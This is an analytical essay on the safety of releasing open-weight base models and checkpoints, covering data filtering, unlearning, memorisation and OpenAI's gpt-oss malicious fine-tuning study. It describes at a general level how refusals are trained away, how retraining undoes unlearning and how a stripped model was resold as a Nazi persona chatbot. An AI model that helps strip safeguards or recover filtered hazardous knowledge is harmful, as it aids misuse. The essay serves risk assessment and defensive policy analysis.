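However capable a model is, it can't work out some facts by reasoning alone, because theory often leaves several possibilities open and only an experiment can show which is right. A model that has never seen the result can only narrow the choice. How much protection this gives depends on how quickly and easily the experiment can be run. In software, an agent can run the program, see that its guess was wrong and try another within seconds, so a model with enough general skill can rediscover much of what a filter removed.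 In biology, testing a wrong guess may take weeks in a laboratory. Developers should therefore expect models to reconstruct filtered knowledge first in hacking, where filters also have the most trouble separating dangerous text from ordinary text.

K3.1 Pro is the closest thing to a test of whether a strong model can reconstruct a filtered ability. Moonshot removed the security material it found, scaled up general training, and got a model that solves four-fifths of its exploit tasks. The model may have rebuilt the ability from general skills or learned it from the unfiltered part of its training data, and Moonshot's comparison can't show which. To find out, researchers would need to filter the subject out of both pretraining and midtraining for a large base model, train the model to reason on harmless problems only, and check whether its score on the missing subject rose along with its other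 scores.

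## What intermediate checkpoints add to the risk

A few developers publish copies of a model from several points in its training, mostly for research, and a misuser can download the same files. A copy from early in training may predate a safeguard, be easier to teach the facts that filtering removed, or retain text that the finished model has lost. But early copies are also less capable, which limits the harm they can do.

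### What a published series contains

The best-known series is EleutherAI's Pythia, eight models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on the same 300-billion-token corpus, the Pile, in the same published order. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) uses checkpoints from every thousandth training step. The published order shows exactly which documents a model saw between one checkpoint and the next, so the researchers could trace changes in the model to particular text. EleutherAI built the suite for this kind of research. One experiment in *Pythia* (2023) tests whether the order of the training data affects which passages a model memorises. If it does, a developer could place sensitive passages where the model is least likely to memorise them.

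Pythia's checkpoint files leave out the optimiser's state, the running averages that the training software uses to set the size of each update. An outsider can therefore train a Pythia checkpoint further but can't resume the original run exactly. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) had to work around this omission.

The Allen Institute published checkpoints for its OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights, and later for Olmo 3. The *LMEnt* suite (2025) has 12 models and a corpus with every mention of a person, place or thing marked, so that researchers can look for the stage of pretraining at which a model learns new facts most readily. The *Hubble* suite (2025) planted known passages in the corpus and tested a checkpoint every 2,000 steps to see how well the model remembered them.

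Checkpoints could also help outsiders verify a developer's claims about its training data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) found that each GPT-2 checkpoint had memorized its most recent training data best, and that this memorization then gradually faded. An auditor with the checkpoints and the claimed data could look for the same pattern. This would be valuable for a release that relies on filtering, because outsiders otherwise have to trust the developer's account of what it removed.

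Arcee AI, an American company, has published an early checkpoint of a much larger model, with about 400 billion weights, of which 13 billion are active for any one token. The company's announcement, *Trinity Large*, describes three versions. Preview is a lightly post-trained assistant. Base is the finished base model, after 17 trillion tokens and midtraining. TrueBase is a copy from the 10-trillion-token mark, before midtraining and without any instruction data. According to the model card, *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, Arcee AI published this version because most base models already contain instruction data or early alignment work, and researchers can use this one to study what pretraining alone teaches. The card also lists "Not aligned for safety, helpfulness, or conversational tone" as a known limitation.

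### Which checkpoints escape the safeguard

Suppose three developers each want to publish a base model that knows little about dangerous viruses, along with every checkpoint from its training.

One developer filters its entire training corpus, so the safeguard covers every checkpoint, since each was trained only on filtered text. Later checkpoints will have learned at least as much as earlier ones from any documents the filter missed.

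Another developer might filter only the midtraining data. Every checkpoint from before midtraining has then trained on the unfiltered corpus, but so has the finished base model, and leaving a subject out of the last stage doesn't remove what the model learned earlier. In the biology study by O'Brien and colleagues, most of the flagged text was in the pretraining data, because pretraining was ten times as long as midtraining and the blocklist flagged a similar share of documents in both. Filtering midtraining alone would usually let through far more than half of the unwanted documents, and in Roland and colleagues' test, letting through half was enough for a model to learn most of a subject.

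Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement directly. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with four combinations of stricter and looser filters, but all four filtered both stages. The models scored within three points of one another on the robust version of WMDP-Bio. A midtraining filter would do more against an ability that comes mostly from midtraining. Moonshot believed this was partly true of hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro. In that case, the earlier checkpoints would be weak at the task anyway, and the model to keep private would be the comparison version Moonshot trained without the removal.

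A developer may instead train on all the data and then use unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge from the base model. Every checkpoint released from before the unlearning still has that knowledge, so anyone can get it by downloading a different file from the same page. O'Brien and colleagues, for research, published both their unfiltered base model and a version with circuit breaking.

Intermediate checkpoints save a skilled misuser only a little work, because further training easily undoes unlearning. When Rathi and Radford retrained a model that had been through RMU, an unlearning method, its error on medical text fell steeply almost immediately. The checkpoints are more helpful to the much larger group of people who can run a model but can't retrain one.

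### Safeguards that start partway through pretraining

A developer can also train a model against a subject during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested this with medicine as the unwanted subject, in models with 113 million to about 1 billion weights. They ranked web documents by how medical they were and removed the top ones, up to 20% of the corpus. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step to lower the probability the model gave to the most medical quarter of the removed text.

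At the largest size tested, the model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens of medical papers to bring its prediction error down to that of an unfiltered model. A filtered model with RMU added afterwards needed 0.15 million, and the model with suppression during pretraining needed 2.09 million. The suppression had little effect on general text but made the model somewhat worse at biology.

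The advantage over filtering is about twentyfold, but 2.09 million tokens is 0.01% of the pretraining budget and would cost an attacker almost nothing. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were still behind after 305 million tokens. The two results aren't directly comparable, because matching another model's prediction error on medical papers is a different task from answering exam questions. After longer retraining, the suppressed models were no better protected on medical exam questions than models with token filtering. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model once and don't claim that the trend continues at larger sizes or with real hazards.

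For a published series of checkpoints, the most useful part of the study is the test of when to begin suppression. Glarou and Jaggi started suppression at different points in pretraining, keeping the number of suppression steps the same and choosing the strength so that the damage to general ability was similar. The table shows how much retraining each model needed, as a multiple of what a model with filtering alone needed.

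| Weights | Suppression from the start | From 20% of the way | From 60% of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 224 million | 4.1 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| 521 million | 13.5 | – | 16.0 |

Starting at 60% gave the most resistance at every size. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that early in pretraining a model hasn't yet separated medicine from the subjects around it, so pushing against medicine damages features it shares with other subjects.

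A developer who publishes only the final model should probably start suppression late. If it publishes the whole series of checkpoints, a late start leaves those from more than half of pretraining without suppression, and a misuser can begin from one of them. Those checkpoints were still trained on filtered data, because Glarou and Jaggi applied the filter from the first token. At 521 million weights, suppressing from the beginning kept about 85% of the resistance of a late start and did less damage to the model's biology performance, so a developer would give up little by covering every checkpoint.

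The same applies to safety pretraining, in which the corpus teaches refusals. Sam and colleagues added safety material only partway through training their safest base models, so earlier checkpoints were not trained on written refusals. They observed no obvious loss of ability when they added the material earlier, so a developer who plans to publish checkpoints has less reason to add it late. Publishing a checkpoint without this training would sacrifice little protection in any case, since a misuser can train refusals away.

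### Whether earlier checkpoints are easier to retrain

Even if every checkpoint has the same filter, an earlier one might learn the missing subject more easily. The evidence comes from harmless tasks.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, applied the same instruction tuning to checkpoints from different points in OLMo-1B's pretraining. The base model kept improving with more pretraining, but after tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. It performed about as well as a checkpoint trained on half as much text. They call this catastrophic overtraining.

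Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. They added random noise of a fixed size to small models and found that the damage grew with the amount of pretraining. They also derived the effect for a simplified linear network that learns features one at a time, the strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the error by σ². Random changes to the weights can then damage that feature, which adds 2dγ²σ to the error, where γ is the size of the changes and d is the width of the network. The net change in error is

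2dγ²σ − σ² = (2dγ² − σ)σ.

As long as a new feature's strength σ is above 2dγ², learning it improves the model's performance even after the disturbance. Once training reaches weaker features, each one makes the disturbed model perform worse.

Three things limit what this means for misuse. Springer and colleagues didn't see the effect in OLMo's 7-billion-weight model at up to 3 trillion tokens. When they taught OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, longer pretraining didn't reduce its performance on that task, although the model lost more of its other abilities. The damage also depends partly on how someone retrains the model. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports reducing it by moving gradually from the pretraining data to the new data, or by mixing in some of the old data.

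An experiment on teaching models new facts is closer to what a misuser would attempt. In *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) further trained checkpoints of the 1- and 7-billion-weight OLMo models on abstracts of biomedical papers. They mixed in 130 paragraphs about invented people and things, each appearing ten times. They then measured how well each model completed statements based on those paragraphs and how far its scores fell on six ordinary tests.

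Later checkpoints learned the invented facts less well and forgot more of what they already knew. The earliest ones learned them easily but were poor language models to begin with. Checkpoints from about halfway through pretraining did best overall, and Kim and colleagues recommend them as starting points for adding knowledge. Unlike the overtraining effect, this pattern held for both model sizes.

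Kim and colleagues trace the decline to a narrowing in how a model uses its memory. As pretraining goes on, the model relies on fewer of its stored vectors, so new facts have to overwrite the ones in heavy use. When they artificially raised the activity of little-used vectors in the final model, it learned more and forgot less, but still did worse than the mid-stage checkpoints. Their measure of the narrowing also had a correlation of 0.94 with learning, but this is weaker evidence, because two quantities that both fall steadily during training would correlate strongly even if neither caused the other.

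Other researchers disagree about part of this. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) argues that a heavily pretrained model is more prone both to learn new features and to forget old ones. If that is right, the finished model would be easier to teach than an earlier checkpoint, but would lose some general ability. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that tiny models trained on one language after another eventually became worse at learning a new one. Larger models took longer to decline. Training on a cycle of languages is very different from ordinary pretraining, so this result is only weak evidence about a model like Trinity.

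No published test seems to have compared checkpoints from one run on hazardous knowledge, or even on a stand-in such as WMDP-Bio. O'Brien and colleagues published checkpoints from the end of pretraining, before midtraining, for models trained with no filter and with three strengths of filter, but they left these checkpoints out of their retraining attacks. Anyone could repeat those attacks on a checkpoint from before midtraining and on the finished model, and see which one learns the hazardous knowledge first.

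Attackers have enough computing time but not enough good text, so the result from Kim and colleagues is more worrying than the one from Springer and colleagues. A model that retains more from each pass through the text would learn more from a small collection of papers.

### Text that later checkpoints have forgotten

During training, models memorise some passages word for word and later forget them. A passage counts as extractable if the model, given the beginning, writes out the rest. If Mᵢ is the set of passages someone can extract from checkpoint i, then publishing only the final model exposes Mₙ, while publishing the series exposes M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ … ∪ Mₙ. The second set contains the first, plus any passages that can be extracted from an earlier checkpoint but not from the final model.

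*Hubble* inserted some Wikipedia passages into the training data 256 times each. The model's memory of them rose as it trained on the copies, peaked once it had seen them all, and then declined across later checkpoints. The final model also remembered passages inserted only early in training less well than passages inserted late. An early passage would therefore be easier to find in a checkpoint saved soon after the model trained on it than in the final model.

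Personal data behaves less predictably. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports attempts to extract email addresses from models throughout training. The models memorised more new addresses early in training than later, but they kept forgetting some and memorising others until the end. Some forgotten addresses could be extracted again after the model trained on text containing fragments of them. The paper concludes that the choice of which checkpoint to release may have a larger effect than people had thought on whose data is exposed.

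*Don't Forget!* found that the 1-billion-weight Pythia model did much of its memorising early in training. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) compared seven evenly spaced Pythia checkpoints with the finished model. Most of what a partly trained model had memorised was still there at the end, but it had not yet memorised much of what the finished model would. For memorised text in general, then, an early checkpoint adds little to the final one. Much of that text is probably boilerplate that recurs throughout a corpus, so the model keeps relearning it. An email address that appears on only a few pages isn't reinforced this way, and this is the kind of text a model memorises and later forgets.

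If a filter for private data misses someone's address or medical details, the finished model may have forgotten them, but a published intermediate checkpoint may still contain them. The developer therefore can't rely on forgetting during training to remove what the filter missed. Checkpoints add the least exposure when the corpus is public, as it is for Pythia and Olmo 3, because anyone can search the text directly. They add more when the developer keeps the data private.

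Filters for hazardous subjects also miss some documents, and a checkpoint saved just after the model trains on one might recall it better than the finished model does. This is a smaller concern because the *Hubble* curves come from passages repeated 256 times, while a technical paper that gets through a filter will usually appear once or a few times.

### Weaker models and what to publish

Early checkpoints are less capable, as the scores of Olmo 3's checkpoints on everyday procedures showed. Someone who wants an early checkpoint to match the finished model has to do the rest of the training. For Trinity, that would mean training on another 7 trillion tokens, and Arcee used 2,048 GPUs to train the model.

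An early checkpoint isn't always weak, though. After 10 trillion of its 17 trillion training tokens, TrueBase answers 78.5% of MMLU questions correctly, slightly more than the finished Olmo 3 base model, although the two teams may have tested differently. It also scores 40.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions where guessing gets 25%. A checkpoint from late in a large run can be more useful to someone seeking to misuse it than the best version of a smaller model, so a developer should judge each checkpoint by its own ability.

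A developer who filters data from the start of pretraining can publish the intermediate checkpoints at little extra risk. Each checkpoint has the same gap in its knowledge as the final model, and most are worse at everything else. Checkpoints from the middle of pretraining might still learn the missing subject more readily, which the developer could test before release by running the same retraining attack on several of them.

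When a developer filters only midtraining data, the important decision is whether to publish the base model. If the hazard is spread through the pretraining corpus, the finished base model has most of it, and releasing a weaker checkpoint from a few weeks earlier adds little risk.

A developer who relies on unlearning should keep every checkpoint from before the unlearning private, or else assess the release as if it had no safeguard. If a developer introduces suppression late in pretraining, the same applies to checkpoints from before it began, although filtering the data from the start of pretraining would still protect them.

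TrueBase fits none of these cases, because its model card doesn't mention removing hazardous subjects from the data. Arcee also published the finished base model, which had the full 17 trillion tokens of training, midtraining and a context extension, according to its model card, Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base*. A misuser would usually do better with that version. TrueBase handles only 8,192 tokens at once, enough for about one of the papers that O'Brien and colleagues used for retraining, so it would poorly suit anyone who planned to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt.

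## Who releases base models, and why OpenAI did not

Arcee published an early checkpoint and did not mention any data filtering. OpenAI did more to make a base model safe to publish by filtering the training data for gpt-oss, but it released only the finished assistants.

### Current practice

The table shows which developers published a base model and what protection, if any, is known to apply to the model at that stage. The refusal rates for Llama and Qwen come from the outside tests in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* and *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*

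| Release | Base model published? | Known protection before post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (Allen Institute) | Yes, with checkpoints | Probably a few refusals, from instruction data in midtraining |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | Yes | Refused 21% of harmful prompts |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Yes | Refused 97.5% of harmful requests |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | Yes | No refusal training |
| Trinity Large (Arcee AI) | Yes, with one early checkpoint | Arcee warns that the checkpoint is not aligned for safety |
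| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | Apparently not | Moonshot removed security material from midtraining |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | No | OpenAI filtered weapons-related text out of pretraining |
| Evo 2 (DNA sequences) | Yes | Its developers left out viruses that infect animals and plants |

Evo 2, which isn't a language model, is the clearest example of a published base model whose training data was filtered to limit a dangerous ability. The Llama and Qwen refusals are probably by-products of the training text. Moonshot seems to have changed its policy between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

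Developers who publish weights have usually judged the danger by how often the model refuses harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) give Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. They object that a refusal rate describes only the released version, which a determined attacker will modify.

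Outsiders can rarely check what a developer removed from its data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Olmo 3 is unusual in having a public corpus.

The European Union's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, neither requires nor forbids publishing a base model, so developers can decide for themselves. Its strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, including with adversarial attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Developers who publish weights under a free licence are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork,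 unless the model has systemic risk. All developers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to the Act's preamble, compliance may be harder to ensure once a model is openly available.

gpt-oss was probably below the threshold. OpenAI reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors. Each can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use, so the total is at most about 7.6 × 10²⁴, unless OpenAI used much more computation on steps that the figure leaves out.

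### How OpenAI prepared gpt-oss

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in March 2025 that the company would publish an open-weight model, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that Altman postponed the mid-July launch a few days beforehand, saying the team needed more time for safety tests and for reviewing "high-risk areas". Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, explained the extra care by saying, "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI released the models on 5 August.

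OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a text-only corpus of trillions of tokens, with an emphasis on science, coding and general knowledge. To remove hazardous text, OpenAI reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o, an earlier hosted model, which target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. The main concern for gpt-oss was hazardous biological knowledge. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI also kept only about half of the text from several biology-related datasets.

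OpenAI described its filter in much less detail than O'Brien and colleagues described their biology filter. The model card gives no figures for how much text the filter removed, how many hazardous documents it caught, or how much harmless text it removed with them. OpenAI also published no comparison with a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

The company gave more detail about its refusal training, which used deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. OpenAI also trained the models to rank instructions by priority, so that a company running gpt-oss can set rules its users can't override. Both models did about as well as OpenAI's hosted o4-mini at refusing requests for disallowed content and resisting known tricks for getting around refusals. They were worse than o4-mini at following the ranking, and OpenAI writes that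 it doesn't fully understand why.

### The worst-case fine-tuning study

OpenAI rates dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy with levels for each kind of risk. In biology, a model reaches the High level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. Before releasing the two gpt-oss models, the company asked whether an attacker could train the larger one to reach the High level, and whether the release would add much to what people could already do with other open models.

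Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, has good training software, can collect specialist data and can spend at least a million dollars on computing, but can't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers acted as this attacker themselves, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning tools and a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b. They call the procedure malicious fine-tuning.

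OpenAI first used additional reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying, which brought its refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% without lowering its score on difficult science questions. This was unsurprising given earlier work on open models, but here a developer had demonstrated it on its own model before release.

For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and gave it practice on public and internal sets of biology questions. They also built extra exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, because early tests showed that the model was furthest behind human experts on this task.

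They compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, and with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The table gives the fine-tuned model's results on the four main biology tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about know-how that is rarely written down | One point better | Level with Kimi K2 |
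| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a published protocol | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Answer long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find the error in an unpublished protocol | Worse | Clearly better |

Most of the gains over the released gpt-oss came from removing the refusals and adding the browser. On the long threat questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model exceeded the human expert baseline. But every model, including o3, scored below the expert threshold on TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI commissioned this benchmark from scientists, who wrote out protocols that they had used themselves and that can't be found online. The threshold was 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

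SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

The model's hacking ability improved much less. The team trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string. Its score on a separate set of professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and ended three points below o3's. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints.

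Wallace and colleagues offer two reasons. The released gpt-oss hadn't refused any of the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Its failures were also mostly general, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning a good approach too early, and its ordinary training had already tried to correct these. Consistent with this, Moonshot later found that Kimi K3.1 Pro got better at hacking with general training. Three other methods, including letting the model choose the best of several next steps, added at most four percentage points. By extrapolation, the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be feasible for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably expose an intruder on a live network.

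OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either field. The company also concluded that the release might add a little to the biological abilities of open models but wouldn't significantly advance them.

### How far to trust the conclusion

Outside reviewers METR (an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities), SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang read a draft for OpenAI and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. TroubleshootingBench came out of this process. One of the urgent recommendations OpenAI rejected was to give the model stronger supporting software in every test, which it expected to bring little further gain.

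OpenAI's comparison with other open models was uneven in a way that strengthens its conclusion. OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model and tested the three main open rivals without a browser. With the same treatment, the rivals would probably have scored higher, narrowing gpt-oss's lead.

The timing of rival releases matters more. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally outperformed R1. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the tests, and OpenAI relied on them in concluding that gpt-oss wouldn't significantly advance the field. If no rival had published a stronger model that summer, the same evidence would have made a weaker case for release.

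Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people can already do with other models and sources. If developers judge releases by this measure alone, each can release a model slightly better than the last, point to the small difference, and so raise the baseline for the next developer. The blogger thezvi makes this argument in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* and thinks that one of OpenAI's biology charts shows a potentially substantial jump. Wallace and colleagues recognise the danger and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. OpenAI did apply an absolute limit, the High threshold. Such a limit stops risk from rising indefinitely in this way, as long as developers keep to it.

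Other outside opinion was mostly favourable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised the company for fine-tuning the model and for publishing which recommendations it had rejected. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was mostly satisfied with the biology tests, though he estimated about a 25% chance that people would later judge the model to have been High. He still thought the release made the world safer on balance.

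The study has fairly serious limitations. The training sets were small, and the hacking set included no real flaws that were still unknown to the software's makers. Most of the tests are harmless stand-ins. The results are also from 2025, and open models have improved a great deal since then, so the results don't show whether a developer could release a much stronger model on the same reasoning today.

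### What the study shows about the filter

Wallace and colleagues also tried to see whether halving the biology data had weakened gpt-oss. They compared it with o4-mini, which does about as well on general tests but was trained without the halving, and which they expected to be better at biology. After they removed o4-mini's refusals in the same way, the two models did about equally well on the biology tests.

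They conclude that filtering the pretraining data "did not lead to easy wins". They add that an attacker who trains gpt-oss further on biology text may not get quick wins either.

The first conclusion is fair within limits, but the experiment mostly tests the effect of halving ordinary biology text. The paper doesn't state whether o4-mini's data had also gone through the filter for weapons material. If it had, the comparison shows nothing about that filter. Halving ordinary biology text is a mild measure, and Roland and colleagues' test, which left in half of the unwanted documents, suggests that it should have little effect. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss and o4-mini separately, so other differences between them could have hidden an effect.

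The second conclusion is weaker. If a model does well on half of the ordinary biology text, the other half may add little, but the hazardous documents that OpenAI removed may contain facts that the model never saw anywhere else. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that putting the filtered documents back might produce further gains, but they didn't try it.

OpenAI left out the attack that matters most for a model whose only safeguard is filtering. O'Brien and colleagues ran it cheaply on their smaller model. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a million dollars or more but focused on reinforcement learning, which is better suited to teaching skills and removing refusals than to restoring missing facts. The web browser may have made up for some missing facts, as the supplied abstracts did in the biology study, but OpenAI didn't measure the browser's effect separately from the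 training's.

On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8% correctly without a browser, compared with 23.4% for o4-mini. OpenAI attributes the lower score to the model's size. A gap in its knowledge of viruses could therefore come from the filter, its size or the rest of its training data.

### No stated reason for withholding the base model

OpenAI does not discuss publishing the base model, or give a reason for withholding it, in its launch post, its model card or the worst-case study. Wallace and colleagues use the words "base gpt-oss", but they mean the finished model before their own extra training. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open releases are, lists the gpt-oss download under "Base Model Weights", which is misleading because the download is the post-trained assistant.

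Nathan Lambert, who works on the Olmo models, wrote in the Interconnects newsletter post *gpt-oss* on launch day that anyone following the field would have expected OpenAI to withhold the base models. He thought the decision mattered substantially for researchers, who get the most use out of small base models with 1 to 7 billion weights, and he expected them to keep using Qwen.

OpenAI's list of releases from 9 July to 4 November 2026 includes the GPT-6 models and voice and image products, but no open-weight models.

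That leaves inference. Outsiders have suggested motives for how OpenAI designed and released gpt-oss, though most weren't writing about the base model in particular.

### Safety

OpenAI's public conduct is consistent with a safety motive for withholding the base model. The company delayed the launch for safety tests, and in a launch statement that thezvi reproduces, Altman says it worked hard on the most serious safety issues, "especially around biosecurity". A base model would have lacked refusal training, and OpenAI had no published evidence that its data filter was a sufficient safeguard on its own.

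But OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss on the grounds that the model stayed below the company's High capability threshold even after OpenAI's researchers had removed its refusals. By that reasoning, a base model should pass too, since it is normally weaker than the assistant built from it. OpenAI would still have had to test the base model, because an attacker might get further by starting from it. It is plausible that OpenAI withheld the base model for safety, but the evidence is circumstantial.

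### Copyright

Published weights can contain memorised passages from copyrighted works. Explaining in Interconnects why American companies are hesitant about open releases in general, Lambert wrote that they face open lawsuits over matters such as copyright and can't un-release a model. Post-training offers some protection because it can teach an assistant not to recite. One user quoted by thezvi couldn't get gpt-oss to acknowledge that he was typing the lyrics of a well-known song. A base model has no such training and would be more likely to continue a book from its opening.

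There is a little direct evidence that gpt-oss memorized some of its training text. According to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base*, an outside researcher tried to rebuild the smaller base model, and the resulting model reproduced three of the six book excerpts he tested.

Some outsiders think OpenAI had already dealt with the copyright problem by choosing different training data. VentureBeat's *The initial reactions to OpenAI's landmark open source gpt-oss models* quotes a researcher at the AI company Prime Intellect who guessed that OpenAI had pretrained mostly on synthetic text (text written by other models) to avoid copyright issues. The guess is based on how little the model seems to know about the world. If it were right, the base model would contain fewer copyrighted passages and OpenAI would have less reason to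 withhold it. But the recited excerpts suggest that the data still included real books or long quotations from them. Copyright would explain withholding a base model in particular better than most other motives do, but nobody with inside knowledge has confirmed that it was the reason.

### Competition

Releasing a base model would show rivals what OpenAI's pretraining achieves on its own, and they could add their own post-training to it. The headline of Goldman's (2025) *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* described the company as keeping "its most valuable IP under wraps". In Interconnects, Lambert called base models "potentially even more revealing" than what OpenAI had released and urged the company to take more risk.

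Competition may well explain why OpenAI kept its training data and code private, but it explains the missing base model less well. OpenAI published the models' raw written-out reasoning, which competitors can use to train their own models, and chose a licence with almost no restrictions. thezvi considers this the main practical drawback of the release and expected Chinese companies to take advantage of it. A company mainly worried about rivals would have had more reason to hide the reasoning than the base model, because pretraining methods are harder to infer from a model's weights.

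### Product focus

The simplest explanation is that a base model wasn't part of the product. OpenAI presents gpt-oss as a reasoning model for developers, companies and governments to run on their own machines, and stresses its use of tools and its low cost. Lambert concluded in Interconnects that OpenAI was targeting businesses rather than researchers. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, who says he has no inside knowledge, argues that OpenAI needed a model that would beat Chinese ones on benchmarks without causing a scandal. He thinks the model didn't need to be good at much else, because OpenAI earns its money from closed models.

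The way OpenAI built the models gives this some technical support. The company compressed most of the weights to about four bits each, which lets the larger model fit on one graphics processor, and ran post-training with that compression in place. A base model from before that stage would have needed either its own compression and testing or several processors to run, which would have conflicted with OpenAI's aim of cheap, convenient deployment.

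OpenAI's own documents support this explanation better than the others, at least as an account of what the company was trying to make. They explain less about why it left out a base model it already had. Altman hoped the release would "enable new kinds of research", and a base model would have helped with that for little extra effort. Indifference to researchers could explain the omission, but so could a small worry about safety or copyright, since releasing the base model had little commercial upside.

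## Does withholding the base model reduce misuse?

OpenAI has not explained why it kept the gpt-oss base models, but anyone can still examine the safety case for such a decision. It depends on four premises:

1. Refusal training still protects weights that people have downloaded.
2. A base model gives a misuser something that the finished model does not.
3. What remains in the base model is hazardous.
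4. No equally capable substitute is available.

A developer who believes all four has good reason to publish only the finished assistant. If people can easily remove the assistant's refusals, they can already get roughly the same thing as the base model. If the base model contains no dangerous knowledge, withholding it protects nobody. If another company has published an equally good base model, misusers can download that instead.

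### Refusals after the download

People can train refusals away cheaply, and the model keeps most of its ability. OpenAI did this to gpt-oss before release. Thinking Machines, the company behind the open Inkling models, describes doing the same to its own models in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* and concludes that refusals aren't "a durable safeguard". Outsiders do it routinely. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have retrained thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

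In October 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, put hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make to more than 130 models and scored how consistently each refused. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 as released and about 3 after someone stripped out its refusals. Every stripped model failed the test. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 21% of harmful prompts in the earlier study of post-training. The two tests differ too much for a close comparison, but a stripped assistant seems to be at least as compliant as the base model.

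The cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos goes further in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, calling the safeguards on downloaded models "effectively meaningless". That is too strong, because most people never modify the models they use. In Tech Against Terrorism's test, unmodified open models scored about as well as closed ones. They will usually refuse people who ask for something terrible on impulse, and some of those people will stop there.

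The refusals also carry over when another company hosts the model, so a firm that builds a chatbot on gpt-oss gets OpenAI's refusal training without extra work. It doesn't get OpenAI's other protections, and the company warns in the model card that some businesses will need extra safeguards to match those of OpenAI's own products.

Hosted copies can lose their refusals too. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) summarises guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA, which warn that someone may have altered a model before a company obtains it and that further training or compression can weaken its protections without hurting its performance. Some hosts remove the refusals deliberately. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* describes a self-identified Nazi who removed a model's refusals, gave it a persona and sold access to it as a chatbot.

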